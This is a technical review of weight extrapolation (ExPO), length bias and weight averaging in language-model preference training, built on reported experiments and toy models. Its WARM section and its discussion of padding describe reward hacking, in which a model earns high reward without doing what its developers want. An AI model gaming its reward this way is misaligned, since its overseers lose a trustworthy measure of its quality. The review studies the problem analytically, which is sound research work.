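The best α fell from 25 to 0.3 as training lengthened. Much of this drop occurs because a short run produces a small Δθ, which needs a larger multiple to reach the same place. If the weights moved along a straight line at constant speed, the 20% run would have covered 0.2 of the full run's distance, and ExPO with α = 2.5 would take it to 3.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the 5% run, 0.9 for the 10% run, 0.6 for the 40% run and 1.3 for the full run. These distances vary by a factor of about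 two, while α varies by a factor of about 80. The distances are only approximate, because the real learning rate rises and then decays, and training doesn't follow a straight line.

The gain from extrapolation also depends on the slope at θ1. As training approaches the best point along its direction, this slope falls towards zero, so extrapolating adds little.

Neither explanation accounts for all of the results. If ExPO only continued the same path, the 40% run should do at least as well as the 20% run, but its best reward was 5.80, compared with 6.08. Zheng and colleagues argue that the direction itself had deteriorated. A model trained on 5% or 10% of the data had too few pairs to find an accurate direction. They suspect that by 40% the model had begun to use length as a shortcut, since even a small α made its answers much longer.

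This would make stopping training early useful for more than saving time, provided that the model learns useful features before it learns the shortcut. The order of the training data should then matter too, and the runs sorted by length test this directly.

This saves much of the training, because a 20% run takes a fifth of the steps and the search for α only requires generating and scoring answers. But a developer relying on this needs to know when to stop training, and the experiment identified 20% as the best point only by training and testing all five models.

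### Losses on other tasks

Preference training can reduce a model's other abilities, as DPO did in Shao and colleagues' maths tests. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. Extrapolation multiplies all of Δθ, so it can amplify such losses along with the gains.

Zheng and colleagues tested the twelve released models on six standard benchmarks and found a slight overall improvement. Results on individual benchmarks differed more. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, improved for all twelve. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell for nine, but never by more than 0.8 points. GSM8K, the school maths test, had by far the largest changes:

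| Model | α | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 0.3 | 67.3% | 59.6% |
| Tulu 2 70B, DPO | 0.5 | 62.6% | 59.4% |
| Snorkel 7B | 0.3 | 36.1% | 34.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.5 | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.3 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.1 | 11.4% | 27.3% |

Accuracy on GSM8K fell in six of the twelve models and rose in the other six. A developer who looked only at the average would miss a loss of almost 8 points in the Llama 3 model, one of the strongest in the set.

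Simple amplification does not easily explain the largest changes. If the Llama 3 model's maths accuracy fell linearly, a loss of 7.7 points at α = 0.3 would mean that preference training had already lowered it by about 26 points. More likely, accuracy drops faster beyond the aligned model than before it. The Zephyr beta score more than doubled at α = 0.1, which may reflect changes in answer formatting as much as in mathematical ability. Scores for the SFT models would help settle this, but the comparison includes only the aligned models and their extrapolated versions.

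The search scores answers to general chat prompts, so it does not protect against such losses. Someone who needs a model for maths would have to include maths problems when choosing α.

### Which pairs of models work

The argument for ExPO depends on quality rising along the line from the first model's weights to the second's. Zheng and colleagues tried ExPO on four pairs of models for which this was doubtful, with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and found no improvement for any pair.

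Extrapolating from Mistral 7B's pretrained model through its SFT model made the answers worse. Extrapolating from one Mistral SFT model through another, trained from a different pretrained model, produced a model that collapsed. The other pairs were two versions of OpenChat and two of Google's Gemma. In both pairs, the second model was a separate release and, as far as Zheng and colleagues knew, was not trained from the first. They suggest that quality along the line through two such models can peak between them and start to fall before the second, even if the second is better than the first, as in the 2γ − 1.5γ² example.

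*Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports a different result for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It starts from one pretrained model, extrapolates separately through two SFT models, and merges the results. It reports that the extrapolated models perform better than the SFT models they came from. Both findings can be true if the outcome depends on the models and tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested only one pair of pretrained and SFT models, and used a reward model for chat preferences, which SFT doesn't directly optimize.

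*PEO* (2025) extends extrapolation to two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, each with a weight that developers can adjust after training. A search over values from 0.1 to 2.0 gave weights of 0.75 and 0.50 for both Llama 1 7B and Llama 3 8B. Separate weights could let a developer push one goal further than the other, but they would not separate length from helpfulness if the helpfulness data already mixes the two.

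### Extrapolating reinforcement-learning runs

The most detailed later work extrapolates RLVR runs. An automatic check supplies the reward in these runs, so the tests avoid the biases of a preference judge. They can also compare an extrapolated model with the one that further training produced.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* includes an independent test of ExPO. Its researchers trained three Qwen models with GRPO on maths problems for 500 steps, then tried to match the final accuracy using only the first 75 steps (100 for the largest model). They compared ExPO with extrapolation along a straight line through two checkpoints and with a new method, RELEX.

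RELEX uses every observed step. For each weight matrix, it records how the weights have changed from the start after each step and finds the single direction that best accounts for these changes. It then measures the distance travelled in that direction at each step, fits a straight line to the distances, and uses the line to predict the distance at a later step. It discards movement in all other directions as noise. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

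| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| Line through two checkpoints | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| All 500 steps | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |

ExPO came within about 4 points of full training on each model but never matched it, as it had in the DPO experiment. Part of its apparent gain also came from the training that preceded it. On the smallest model, RELEX's prediction for step 100, only 25 steps beyond the data, already scored 67.8%, so ExPO may have added very little to the model at step 75.

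The test may also underestimate ExPO, because it used a fixed α. If the two-checkpoint line starts at step 0, it has the same formula as ExPO with α = T/75 − 1, where T is the target step. Extrapolating to step 500 then requires α = 5.7. The difference between those two rows could therefore come from the choice of α and starting checkpoint, so it is weak evidence about the principle.

RELEX's results depend on how many steps it observes. Of the windows tested (50, 75, 100 and 125 steps), 75 gave the best accuracy at step 500 for both of the smaller models, so the scores in the table may be somewhat optimistic.

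Extrapolating to much later steps can sharply reduce accuracy, and observing more of the run doesn't always prevent this. With a window of 50 observed steps, the 8B model reached 86.2% at predicted step 400 but only 22.7% at step 1000, far below its accuracy before any reinforcement learning. With a 125-step window, it still reached 85.6% at step 1000. For the 4B model, however, lengthening the window from 75 to 125 steps lowered accuracy at step 1000 from 73.6% to 50.9%.

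*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* limits the error by alternating ordinary training steps with extrapolation along the direction they produced. With 20 training steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, a 1.5B model passed 38% on AIME24 after 180 real steps. Ordinary training needed 1,100 steps, so the paper claims a 6.1-fold speed-up. The best schedule still needed 900 real steps to reach 40%, a speed-up of only 1.6-fold. At equal training budgets, the method consistently improved maths scores but lowered scores on a coding benchmark at two of four budgets.

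According to the same paper, extrapolation can succeed where a higher learning rate fails because adding up many training steps cancels much of their noise before extrapolation multiplies the total change. A single step is mostly noise, and its correlation with the main direction of the run is below 0.03. A tenfold higher learning rate magnifies this noise along with the useful change, and using one reduced AIME24 accuracy from 42% to 32%.

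The paper also tested whether the weights move in nearly straight lines only because they move so little. It measured straightness with R², which is 1 for a perfect line. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, so small changes are not the main cause. The paper attributes the straightness to the noisy reward, which gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame. Rare patterns get lost in that noise, while frequent ones keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning supported this explanation. It raised the median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, although too much noise lowered it again.

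That work does not test whether RLHF with a learned reward model follows equally straight paths. If RLHF does, ExPO would extrapolate along the direction that survives averaging, which is the most consistent one but not necessarily the most valuable. A preference for longer answers could contribute to that direction because it can recur across prompts on every subject.

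## What happens to extrapolation when the data favour length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a preference for length harms the direction that ExPO extrapolates. To exaggerate that preference, they sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by how much longer the chosen answer is than the rejected one, then trained the zephyr SFT model on them with DPO, starting with the largest differences. The comparison runs started from the same SFT model but took the pairs in random order.

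Sorting also determined which pairs a model was trained on, because each run stopped before the end of the dataset. A run of 10% of the steps makes about 48 updates of 128 pairs each, so it uses about 6,100 pairs. In random order these are a sample of the whole dataset, where the chosen answer is 42 tokens longer on average, while in sorted order they are the tenth of the dataset where the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by the most tokens.

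Even at 40% of the steps, the sorted models had probably been trained only on pairs in which the chosen answer was longer. A sorted run has used about 24,400 pairs by then, and Lu and colleagues had found 27,000 such pairs in UltraFeedback. The rule "pick the longer answer" would then be right every time in the sorted models' training data, compared with 56% to 63% of the time in the text datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured. The experiment is therefore a stress test, with a much stronger length bias than developers usually have in their data.

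The table gives the average reward on UltraFeedback's development prompts, from the same open reward model that chose α.

| Share of steps | Best α, random order | Reward before ExPO, random order | Reward after ExPO, random order | Gain, random order | Gain, sorted by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 3.59 | 5.82 | 2.23 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 | 0.50 | none, even at α = 0.1 |

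At 10% and 20% of the steps, the sorted models gained only about 3% as much as the random-order ones. Even these gains may be partly luck, since each is the best result from several values of α, measured on the same prompts used to choose α.

Before extrapolation, the sorted models scored higher than the random-order models at both 10% and 20% of the steps, so a developer comparing the two would have kept the sorted ones. ExPO then raised the random-order models to 5.82 and 6.08, but the sorted models gained only 0.07 and 0.06. To match those scores with such small gains, the sorted models would have had to start at 5.75 and 6.02, both above the 5.66 of the model trained on the full dataset in random order.

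This result is a problem for the 2025 version of the first-order argument, in which the predicted gain from extrapolation is α times the improvement from training. All the runs started from the same SFT model, so the sorted models, which had higher rewards, had improved more. Each unit of α should therefore have added more to them than to the random-order models.

### A toy model of overshooting

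A toy model can reproduce this pattern. It is not fitted to the experiment, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

score = γ − (L − 550)² / 40,000, with L = 250 + bγ

The first term is quality, which rises steadily with the distance γ from the SFT model. The second is a penalty for answers longer or shorter than 550 tokens. That target is based on the random-order runs, in which Zheng and colleagues found that the highest rewards usually came with answers of 500 to 600 tokens. The SFT model writes answers of 250 tokens, and preference training makes the aligned model's answers, at γ = 1, b tokens longer.

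Suppose one training run adds 50 tokens and another adds 500, with the same improvement in quality:

| Model | Length, b = 50 | Score, b = 50 | Length, b = 500 | Score, b = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model (γ = 0) | 250 | −2.25 | 250 | −2.25 |
| Aligned model (γ = 1) | 300 | −0.56 | 750 | 0.00 |
| Extrapolated with α = 0.1 | 305 | −0.40 | 800 | −0.46 |
| Best point on the line | 950 (γ = 14) | 10.00 | 590 (γ = 0.68) | 0.64 |

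With b = 500, the aligned model scores higher than its counterpart with b = 50, just as the sorted models scored higher before extrapolation. The SFT model's answers were too short, and training with b = 500 quickly fixed that by adding a lot of text. But it went past the best length, so the best point on the line lies between the SFT model and the aligned model, and even a small extrapolation lowers the score. With b = 50, the answers are still too short after training, so the model can be extrapolated much further before they become too long.

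Setting the slope of the score to zero gives the best point for any b:

γ* = 300/b + 20,000/b²

This equals 1 when b is about 356. Some extrapolation helps if training adds fewer tokens than that, but if it adds more, the aligned model has already overshot.

However, a failure at α = 0.1 doesn't prove that the model has overshot. The toy model's score falls off equally on either side of its peak, so moving from γ = 1 to γ = 1.1 brings no gain whenever the peak lies below 1.05. The best point could still be slightly beyond the aligned model, although reaching it would bring only a tiny gain.

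The toy model unrealistically lets quality rise without limit, which is why its best answer for b = 50 has 950 tokens, far more than the best answers in the real runs. If quality levelled off, the peak would come sooner, with shorter answers. The toy model can explain why extrapolation works in one case and fails in another, but its values of γ are not predictions.

### Moving back towards the SFT model

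If the aligned model has overshot, reducing γ can raise its score, but it also removes some of the quality that training added, because γ multiplies the whole weight change. In the toy model with b = 500, reducing γ from 1 to 0.68 shortens the answers from 750 tokens to 590 and raises the score from 0 to 0.64, while losing 32% of the added quality. A model that kept all of the quality and wrote 550 tokens would score 1. No value of γ produces that model, because γ changes quality and length together.

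A recent experiment with a bias other than length had a similar result. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages. In an unreleased branch of the work, the team used reinforcement learning to optimize the model against a judge model, and the model lost some abilities that the judge's reward didn't measure. Extrapolating past the trained checkpoint made those losses worse. Interpolating back recovered 41% of what the model had lost, while distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, recovered 81%.

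Another of their training runs produced a large change that was not rewarded. Its rewards covered tasks with checkable answers but did not require the model to answer in the requested language. The share of English answers to questions about passages in Indian languages rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, while the model's mathematics, science and instruction following improved. Extrapolating from such a run would amplify the switch to English along with the better reasoning.

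Moving back helps only if the aligned model has overshot, and ExPO can fail for another reason. Suppose that training adds exactly 300 tokens and no quality at all:

score = −(300γ − 300)² / 40,000

The aligned model now writes 550 tokens and scores 0, the same as the overshot model with b = 500. Extrapolation lowers this score too, but so does moving back, which gives −0.23 at γ = 0.68. This model has learned only to write longer answers, and it has already reached the best length.

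Both versions of the toy model fit the results of the sorted runs. In one, the weight change contains useful learning that excess length hides, and in the other it contains only length. Rewards for blends of the SFT model and the sorted models, with γ between 0 and 1, would help distinguish the two versions. Zheng and colleagues made such blends for other models but did not report any for these.

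### What sorting changes besides length

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model trained on the sorted data learns length as a shortcut, so its weight change no longer points towards what people prefer. The fall in gains from 2.23 and 1.71 points to less than 0.1 supports this conclusion, because ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain so large a drop. But sorting by length also changes other properties of the data, and any of these could contribute.

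The content of pairs with large differences in length may help explain why ExPO failed after training on them. A request for an essay leaves more room for such a difference than a request for a date. A very short rejected answer may be a refusal or may have broken off too early, and the pair would then teach the model to attempt the task or finish it. Pairs with large differences in length may also be easy for the model to learn from. To test this, an experimenter could use GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback to pick another set of pairs with equally large gaps in rating but little difference in length. If ExPO also failed after training on those, easy pairs would be a better explanation than length.

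In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on pairs with a longer chosen answer still improved on its SFT model, which makes the length-only version of the toy model less likely. However, their subset included length differences of every size and they did not test extrapolation, so the comparison provides little evidence about pairs with the largest differences.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the pairs' order from the effect of which pairs were used, because at 10% of the steps the sorted and random-order models have seen mostly different data. Shuffling the sorted run's 6,100 pairs would remove the sorted order but keep the same pairs. Training on the entire dataset in sorted order would differ from the random run only in the order of the pairs.

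A third possibility is that sorting changed how far the weights moved. DPO's initial push on the log-ratios is proportional to the difference in length, so the push from a pair that differs by 400 tokens is almost ten times as large as the push from a pair with the average difference of 42. In sorted order, every pair also pushes in the same direction, whereas in random order some of the pushes cancel.

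The optimizer could strengthen this effect. AdamW, which Zheng and colleagues used, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient that keeps the same sign moves a weight by nearly the full learning rate at each step, while gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel. After 48 steps, the sorted model may have moved much further from the SFT model than the random-order model did.

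Zheng and colleagues did not report the size of Δθ for the sorted runs, so the α values for those runs are hard to compare with those for the random-order runs. But the size of Δθ alone can't explain the missing gains. If both runs had followed the same line at different speeds, the sorted model would have reached the same peak reward with a smaller α. Its peak was lower, so the direction of Δθ must have differed.

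All the runs used one SFT model, one dataset and one scoring model. The scoring model matters because it determines how long an answer can become before its reward falls. In the toy model with b = 500, raising the preferred length from 550 tokens to 900 moves the best point from γ = 0.68 to γ = 1.38. Extrapolation then adds 0.90 to the score of a model that had seemed to overshoot. A scoring model with a strong length bias could therefore hide the failure completely.

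### Repeated data and larger training steps

ExPO also failed after training on random-order data, in a run where long answers were not the obvious cause. Zheng and colleagues trained on the same 20% of the data for three epochs instead of one, and no value of α they tried improved the resulting model. Its answers averaged only 323 tokens, almost the same as the 319-token average of the chosen answers in the training set and well below the 500 to 600 tokens at which rewards usually peaked.

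The toy model predicts the opposite. For an aligned model that writes 323 tokens, b = 73 and the best γ is near 7.9, so extrapolation should have helped a great deal. Something other than overlong answers must have stopped it from helping.

Part of the reason may be that the model had simply trained for longer. The table compares the three-epoch run with the ordinary ones.

| Run, random order | Different pairs | Training steps | Gain from ExPO |
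|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data, one epoch | 12,200 | 95 | 1.71 |
| 40% of the data, one epoch | 24,400 | 191 | 0.50 |
| 20% of the data, three epochs | 12,200 | 286 | none |
| All the data, one epoch | 61,000 | 477 | 0.15 |

The gain shrinks with more steps even when every pair is new. But the full run took far more steps than the three-epoch run and still gained 0.15 points, so repeating the data probably did additional harm. After the first epoch, the model can lower its loss by learning details of pairs it has already seen. These details become part of Δθ, so ExPO multiplies them even though they don't help with new prompts. A difference of 0.15 between single runs is too small to establish this, though it fits Zheng and colleagues' view that the model had overfitted.

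Length may still have played a part. In the 2024 version of the paper, models trained for more epochs or at higher learning rates wrote noticeably longer answers after even a small extrapolation, without a clear increase in reward. An aligned model can therefore write answers of normal length that quickly get longer when it is extrapolated. The toy model misses this because it makes length rise at a constant rate. A developer would need to measure average length at several values of α, not just for the aligned model, and check whether reward rises with length.

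Higher learning rates raise the same difficulty as extra epochs, because they change both what a model learns and how far its weights move. One of the higher settings was 2 × 10⁻⁶, which the paper labels as three times the default of 5 × 10⁻⁷, though it is four times. A model trained at that rate may already have moved much of the distance that ExPO would otherwise have added. This could explain why it had less to gain, but not why its best reward after extrapolation was lower than the default model's. The direction of the weight change must also have become worse, through overfitting, noise or a stronger preference for length.

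Zheng and colleagues also tried the optimizers RMSprop and AdaGrad. Both divide each weight's gradient by a measure of its past size. AdaGrad adds up all the squared gradients since the start of training, so its steps shrink as the run continues. RMSprop uses a moving average that gives old gradients less and less weight, so its steps can stay large. With the same data and learning rate, the two can leave a model at very different distances from its starting point, so an α of 0.5 changes the weights by different amounts. A fair comparison of optimizers would match the models by the size of Δθ or by their reward before extrapolation.

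Length bias and overfitting are hard to separate in these runs because overfitting can cause length bias. Length is easy to learn and predicts the preferred answer in many pairs, so a model that trains too long on limited data may come to rely on it. One could test this by repeating the three-epoch run on pairs whose answers have equal lengths. If extrapolation still failed, that would mean the model had overfitted to something other than length.

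### Models trained with other preference methods

If length bias were the main obstacle to extrapolation, extrapolation should work better on models trained with methods that correct for length. Zheng and colleagues compared several preference methods using Mistral and Llama 3 models from *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the length-averaged loss of that name and reported strong results without exploiting length bias. ExPO only slightly improved the models trained with SimPO and with R-DPO, which penalizes length.

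These small gains are weak evidence against the length explanation, because the models had finished training. ExPO raised the reward of Zheng and colleagues' DPO model, which had no correction for length, by only 0.15 points after full training but by 1.71 points after a fifth of the steps. A better test would apply ExPO to DPO and R-DPO models at 20% of the steps, using both random-order and sorted data. If R-DPO kept more of its gain than DPO on the sorted data, that would be good evidence that length was the cause.

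ExPO did not help a Mistral model trained with KTO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, without needing pairs, so there is no length gap between a chosen and a rejected answer to learn from. It can still learn a length bias if the good answers are longer on average. Like DPO, it scores an answer with a log-ratio summed over its tokens. One model is too little evidence to attribute the failure to the unpaired data, the summed log-ratio or KTO as a whole.

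ExPO also made answers worse when it extrapolated from a pretrained Mistral model through its SFT model. Training the SFT model involved no preference labels, so biased labels can't explain every failure. ExPO relies on the assumption that training moved the model towards higher reward and stopped too early, and in this case that assumption was false.

Extrapolation can also break a model if it goes too far in a useful direction. In the code experiments of Zheng and colleagues at Meta, extrapolating past the model trained with the stricter reward produced correct programs that ran faster, but extreme values introduced format errors. The same kind of controlled comparison between two models could be used to study length. One could subtract the random-order model from the sorted model after the same number of training steps, then move the random-order model in the opposite direction. If the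 difference mostly encodes length, the answers should become shorter with little loss of quality. If the model also became less accurate or refused more often, that would show what else the sorting had changed.

### The collapse of Storm-7B

Zheng and colleagues found that Storm-7B collapsed at α = 0.1. This failure is the hardest to attribute to long answers, because the model's developers had deliberately controlled answer length.

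Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, built Storm-7B from the chat model openchat-3.5-0106 in three rounds of DPO. The first round used the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in Nectar, a preference dataset ranked by GPT-4. In each later round, the latest model generated two answers to each prompt, and a 34-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. That latest model was also the starting point for training and the new reference model.

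Liu and colleagues left length unpenalized in the first round, because the answers were then about as long as those of the leading models. From the second round they added R-DPO's length penalty, set to 0.02 per token. For a pair that differs by 200 tokens, the update's initial weight is about 0.02 if the longer answer won and 0.98 if the shorter one did, so the model learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

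The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with lengths in characters.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| openchat-3.5-0106 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty (Storm-7B) | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, without penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

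Without the penalty, the answers grew to almost three times the length of Storm-7B's and contained meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. The penalty prevented this, and the length-controlled win rate kept rising. On this evidence, Storm-7B was a strong model whose answers were about as long as GPT-4's.

The collapse must have a cause more specific to Storm-7B's training than its starting model or its use of several training rounds. Starling-7b-beta, one of the twelve models that ExPO improved, also began as openchat-3.5-0106, and its best α was 0.5. ExPO also improved two other models trained with iterative DPO, Snorkel 7B and the Llama 3 model, at α = 0.3.

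The weights may already have moved too far. Replacing the reference model after each round limits the change within a round but not the total change over all three. Liu and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the default in the controlled ExPO runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. The size of the final weight change would be more informative. If it was very large, even α = 0.1 would be a large step.

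The model may also have adapted too closely to the reward model that labelled its answers in the later rounds. Its accuracy on school maths problems was 65.8%, down from 72.0% for openchat-3.5-0106, although its score on TruthfulQA rose from 52.5% to 57.6%. A loss this large means training had changed more than the style of its answers. But the loss isn't enough to explain a collapse, since ExPO improved Llama 3 as a chat model while lowering its maths accuracy by almost 8 points.

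The length penalty could have made extrapolation risky. The reward favoured longer answers, the penalty opposed this, and the two effects roughly balanced at the weights where training ended. Because a language model is not linear, extrapolating past those weights could make one effect grow faster than the other. The average length of the collapsed model's answers would help to test this. Very long or very short answers would suggest that the balance had failed, while garbled text of ordinary length would suggest a more general breakdown.

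A normal answer length also does not prove that Storm-7B's answers were free of padding. A model trained with a length penalty can still learn to fill 2,000 characters with text that its reward model scores too highly. Liu and colleagues caution that verbosity and length are not necessarily correlated, and suggest training a reward model to penalize verbosity directly.

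## Why interpolating and averaging weights keep a bias that the models share

Interpolation and weight averaging both stay closer to trained models than ExPO does. Interpolation moves an aligned model part of the way back to its SFT model, and weight averaging takes the mean of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Averaging often makes models more reliable on unfamiliar data because it cancels differences between them. But models trained on the same preference data tend to share a length bias, so averaging tends to preserve it.

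### Between the SFT model and the aligned model

Zheng and colleagues got the idea for ExPO from blends of released models in the Zephyr, InternLM2 and Starling families. The blends produced fluent text, and as γ increased, their average reward under two open reward models rose from the SFT model's level to the aligned model's. Zheng and colleagues write in one place that this "always" happened and in another that it "usually" did, so a few blends may not have followed the pattern.

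Reward can rise because answers improve, because they get longer, or both. Suppose that quality Q and length L each change at a constant rate along the line:

Q(γ) = Q(0) + γq and L(γ) = L(0) + γℓ

Solving the length equation for γ and putting the result into the quality equation gives

Q(γ) − Q(0) = (q/ℓ) · [L(γ) − L(0)]

If training added 10 points of quality and 200 tokens of length, the halfway blend gains 5 points and 100 tokens. The ratio stays at 20 tokens per point of quality at every γ.

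In real models, answer length doesn't rise at a constant rate as γ increases. In the random-order run that stopped at 40% of the steps, ExPO's best extrapolation raised γ from 1 to 1.5, which lengthened the average answer from 407 to 594 tokens. If length had risen at that rate from the start, the SFT model's answers would have averaged 33 tokens, but even the least improved model in these experiments, trained with AdaGrad, averaged 246. Length must therefore rise slowly at first and faster somewhere near or beyond the aligned model.

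This could make a small reduction in γ more worthwhile than the constant-rate formula implies. If length is rising fast at γ = 1 while quality is levelling off, reducing γ to 0.9 would shorten responses a lot with little loss of quality. Measuring the blends' average lengths and length-controlled win rates would test this.

Interpolating further back toward the SFT model loses more of what training changed. After 10% of the steps, the model trained on length-sorted pairs wrote answers of 770 tokens, compared with 262 for its random-order counterpart. If the SFT model writes about 250 tokens and length rises steadily with γ, bringing the sorted model down to 550 tokens takes a γ of 0.58. The blend then also loses 42% of the other changes from training, as in the toy model whose best γ lay below 1.

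### Shared and individual parts of a weight change

Averaging starts from several training runs. The weight change of run i has two parts:

Δθᵢ = s + eᵢ

The shared part s is the average change over all the runs that a developer could make with the same data and recipe. The individual part eᵢ is what is peculiar to run i, for example because it saw the pairs in a different order. Averaging M runs gives

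(Δθ₁ + … + Δθ_M)/M = s + (e₁ + … + e_M)/M

Averaging the weights of M models keeps all of the shared part s. If the individual parts are independent and each has a typical size σ, their sum has a squared size of about Mσ², because the cross terms average out to zero. Dividing the sum by M divides its squared size by M², so the averaged individual part has a squared size of about σ²/M and a typical size of about σ/√M. With four models, it is half as large as in one model.

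Suppose that the bias four models share lengthens their answers by 100 tokens, and that their individual differences add 40, −20, 30 and −10. The models then lengthen their answers by 140, 80, 130 and 90 tokens. If length responds linearly to the weights, a model with the averaged weights lengthens its answers by 110 tokens, which is the full 100 from the shared bias plus the 10 left after the individual effects mostly cancel.

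When models train on the same data, they all learn any skew in it, so the skew is part of what they share. They also share everything useful they learn from the data, which is why averaging works. If each model has its own dataset, the peculiarities of that dataset affect only that model, but a preference for length found in all the datasets is still shared.

Averaging also brings the weight change closer to the shared direction. If s and eᵢ are equally large and at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the weight change and s is 0.71 for one model and 0.89 for the average of four. If someone then extrapolates the average with α = 1, the individual part returns to the size it had in a single model, but the shared part doubles, including any shared length bias.

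### Colour as a stand-in for length

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derived a similar result for a model's errors. For M models whose weights are close together, the expected squared error of the averaged model is approximately

bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M

Bias here means statistical bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all possible runs. Variance measures how much one run's predictions scatter around that average, and covariance measures how much two runs' predictions deviate from it in the same direction. Averaging 20 independent models divides the variance by 20 but leaves the bias unchanged.

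Whether variance or bias dominates depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Variance dominates when the inputs look unfamiliar but the same features still indicate the right answer, because different runs then make different mistakes. If a feature stops indicating the right answer, the runs that rely on it make the same mistakes, and bias dominates. Ramé and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help with unfamiliar inputs and to fail when a spurious feature became misleading.

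They tested both predictions on image classifiers. On OfficeHome, where a classifier must recognise everyday objects in a style of picture absent from its training data, averaging 20 models raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.1%. ColoredMNIST tests the effect of a misleading feature, the colour of handwritten digits. Colour predicts the labels in the training images, but the relation is reversed in the hardest test, where a classifier that relied on colour alone would be right about 10% of the time.

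The result on the reversed colours depended on whether the researchers chose training runs and settings using images like the training images or images like the test images.

| Method | Accuracy, chosen on training-like images | Accuracy, chosen on test-like images |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Average of 20 models | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Fishr | 10.1% | 58.9% |

Averaging did not reduce the reliance on colour. When test-like images were available, averaging did worse than picking the best single model, because it mixed the models that relied less on colour with those that relied on it entirely. Fishr, a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain, did far better, but only when the researchers could choose its settings using images with reversed colours. By analogy, even a method designed to remove length bias may need some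 examples in which longer answers are not better.

During RLHF, the language model's answers drift away from the reward model's training data, and some contain padding, which adds length without improving quality. Averaging the weights of several reward models should make scores for unfamiliar text less erratic, but the averaged model should still overrate padding about as much as the original models did.

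### Weight-averaged reward models

The main test of weight averaging in preference training is *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a language model earns high rewards without doing what its developers want. They fine-tuned up to ten small reward models on the same preference pairs, with the pairs in different orders and slightly different learning rates and dropout settings. Some of the models also started from different checkpoints of a single SFT run. The researchers then averaged the weights into one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

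A language model trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse in quality but didn't raise peak quality, perhaps because the last four were less accurate. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run helped less because they were too similar.

The win rate provides little evidence about length bias, because PaLM-L, the large language model that labelled the training pairs, also judged the final summaries. If PaLM-L favours longer summaries, then the labels, the reward models and the final judgements all share that preference, and padding would raise the win rate. Ramé and colleagues also scored the summaries with a larger, separately pretrained reward model, and averaging did well on that measure too. But a separately pretrained reward model can still learn the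 same preference from the labels.

In another experiment, they swapped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble that averaged the models' scores, and it ranked new summaries more accurately. They argue that each run memorizes wrong labels differently, so the memorized details are in the parts that differ between runs, and averaging shrinks those parts.

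Unlike random label errors, a length skew pushes every training run in the same direction. If the longer summary wins in 60% of pairs, randomly swapping a quarter of the labels lowers that share to 55%, which weakens the push toward longer summaries but doesn't remove it.

Ramé and colleagues use a simplified reward model to explain why averaging weights suppresses rare features more than averaging scores does. One layer of the model extracts features, and the other gives each feature a weight. In any one run, the network learns feature j with probability p_j. Averaging the scores of many such models multiplies that feature's contribution by p_j. Averaging their weights multiplies both the extraction and the feature's weight by p_j, so the contribution is multiplied by p_j². In a network with L layers, the factor would be p_j to the power L.

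The next table applies the two-layer result to three features, with invented probabilities:

| Feature | Runs that learn it | Contribution, averaged scores | Contribution, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance to the question | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Correct dose of a drug | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 |

In the weight-averaged model, length contributes 25 times as much as the correct dose, whereas all three features would contribute equally in a single run that learned them all. Averaging can thus make a model rely relatively more on length if the features that matter are harder to learn. The theory assumes unrelated features and a very large number of runs, so the exact ratio means little. The gains in the summarization experiments suggest that averaging removed more noise than useful knowledge.

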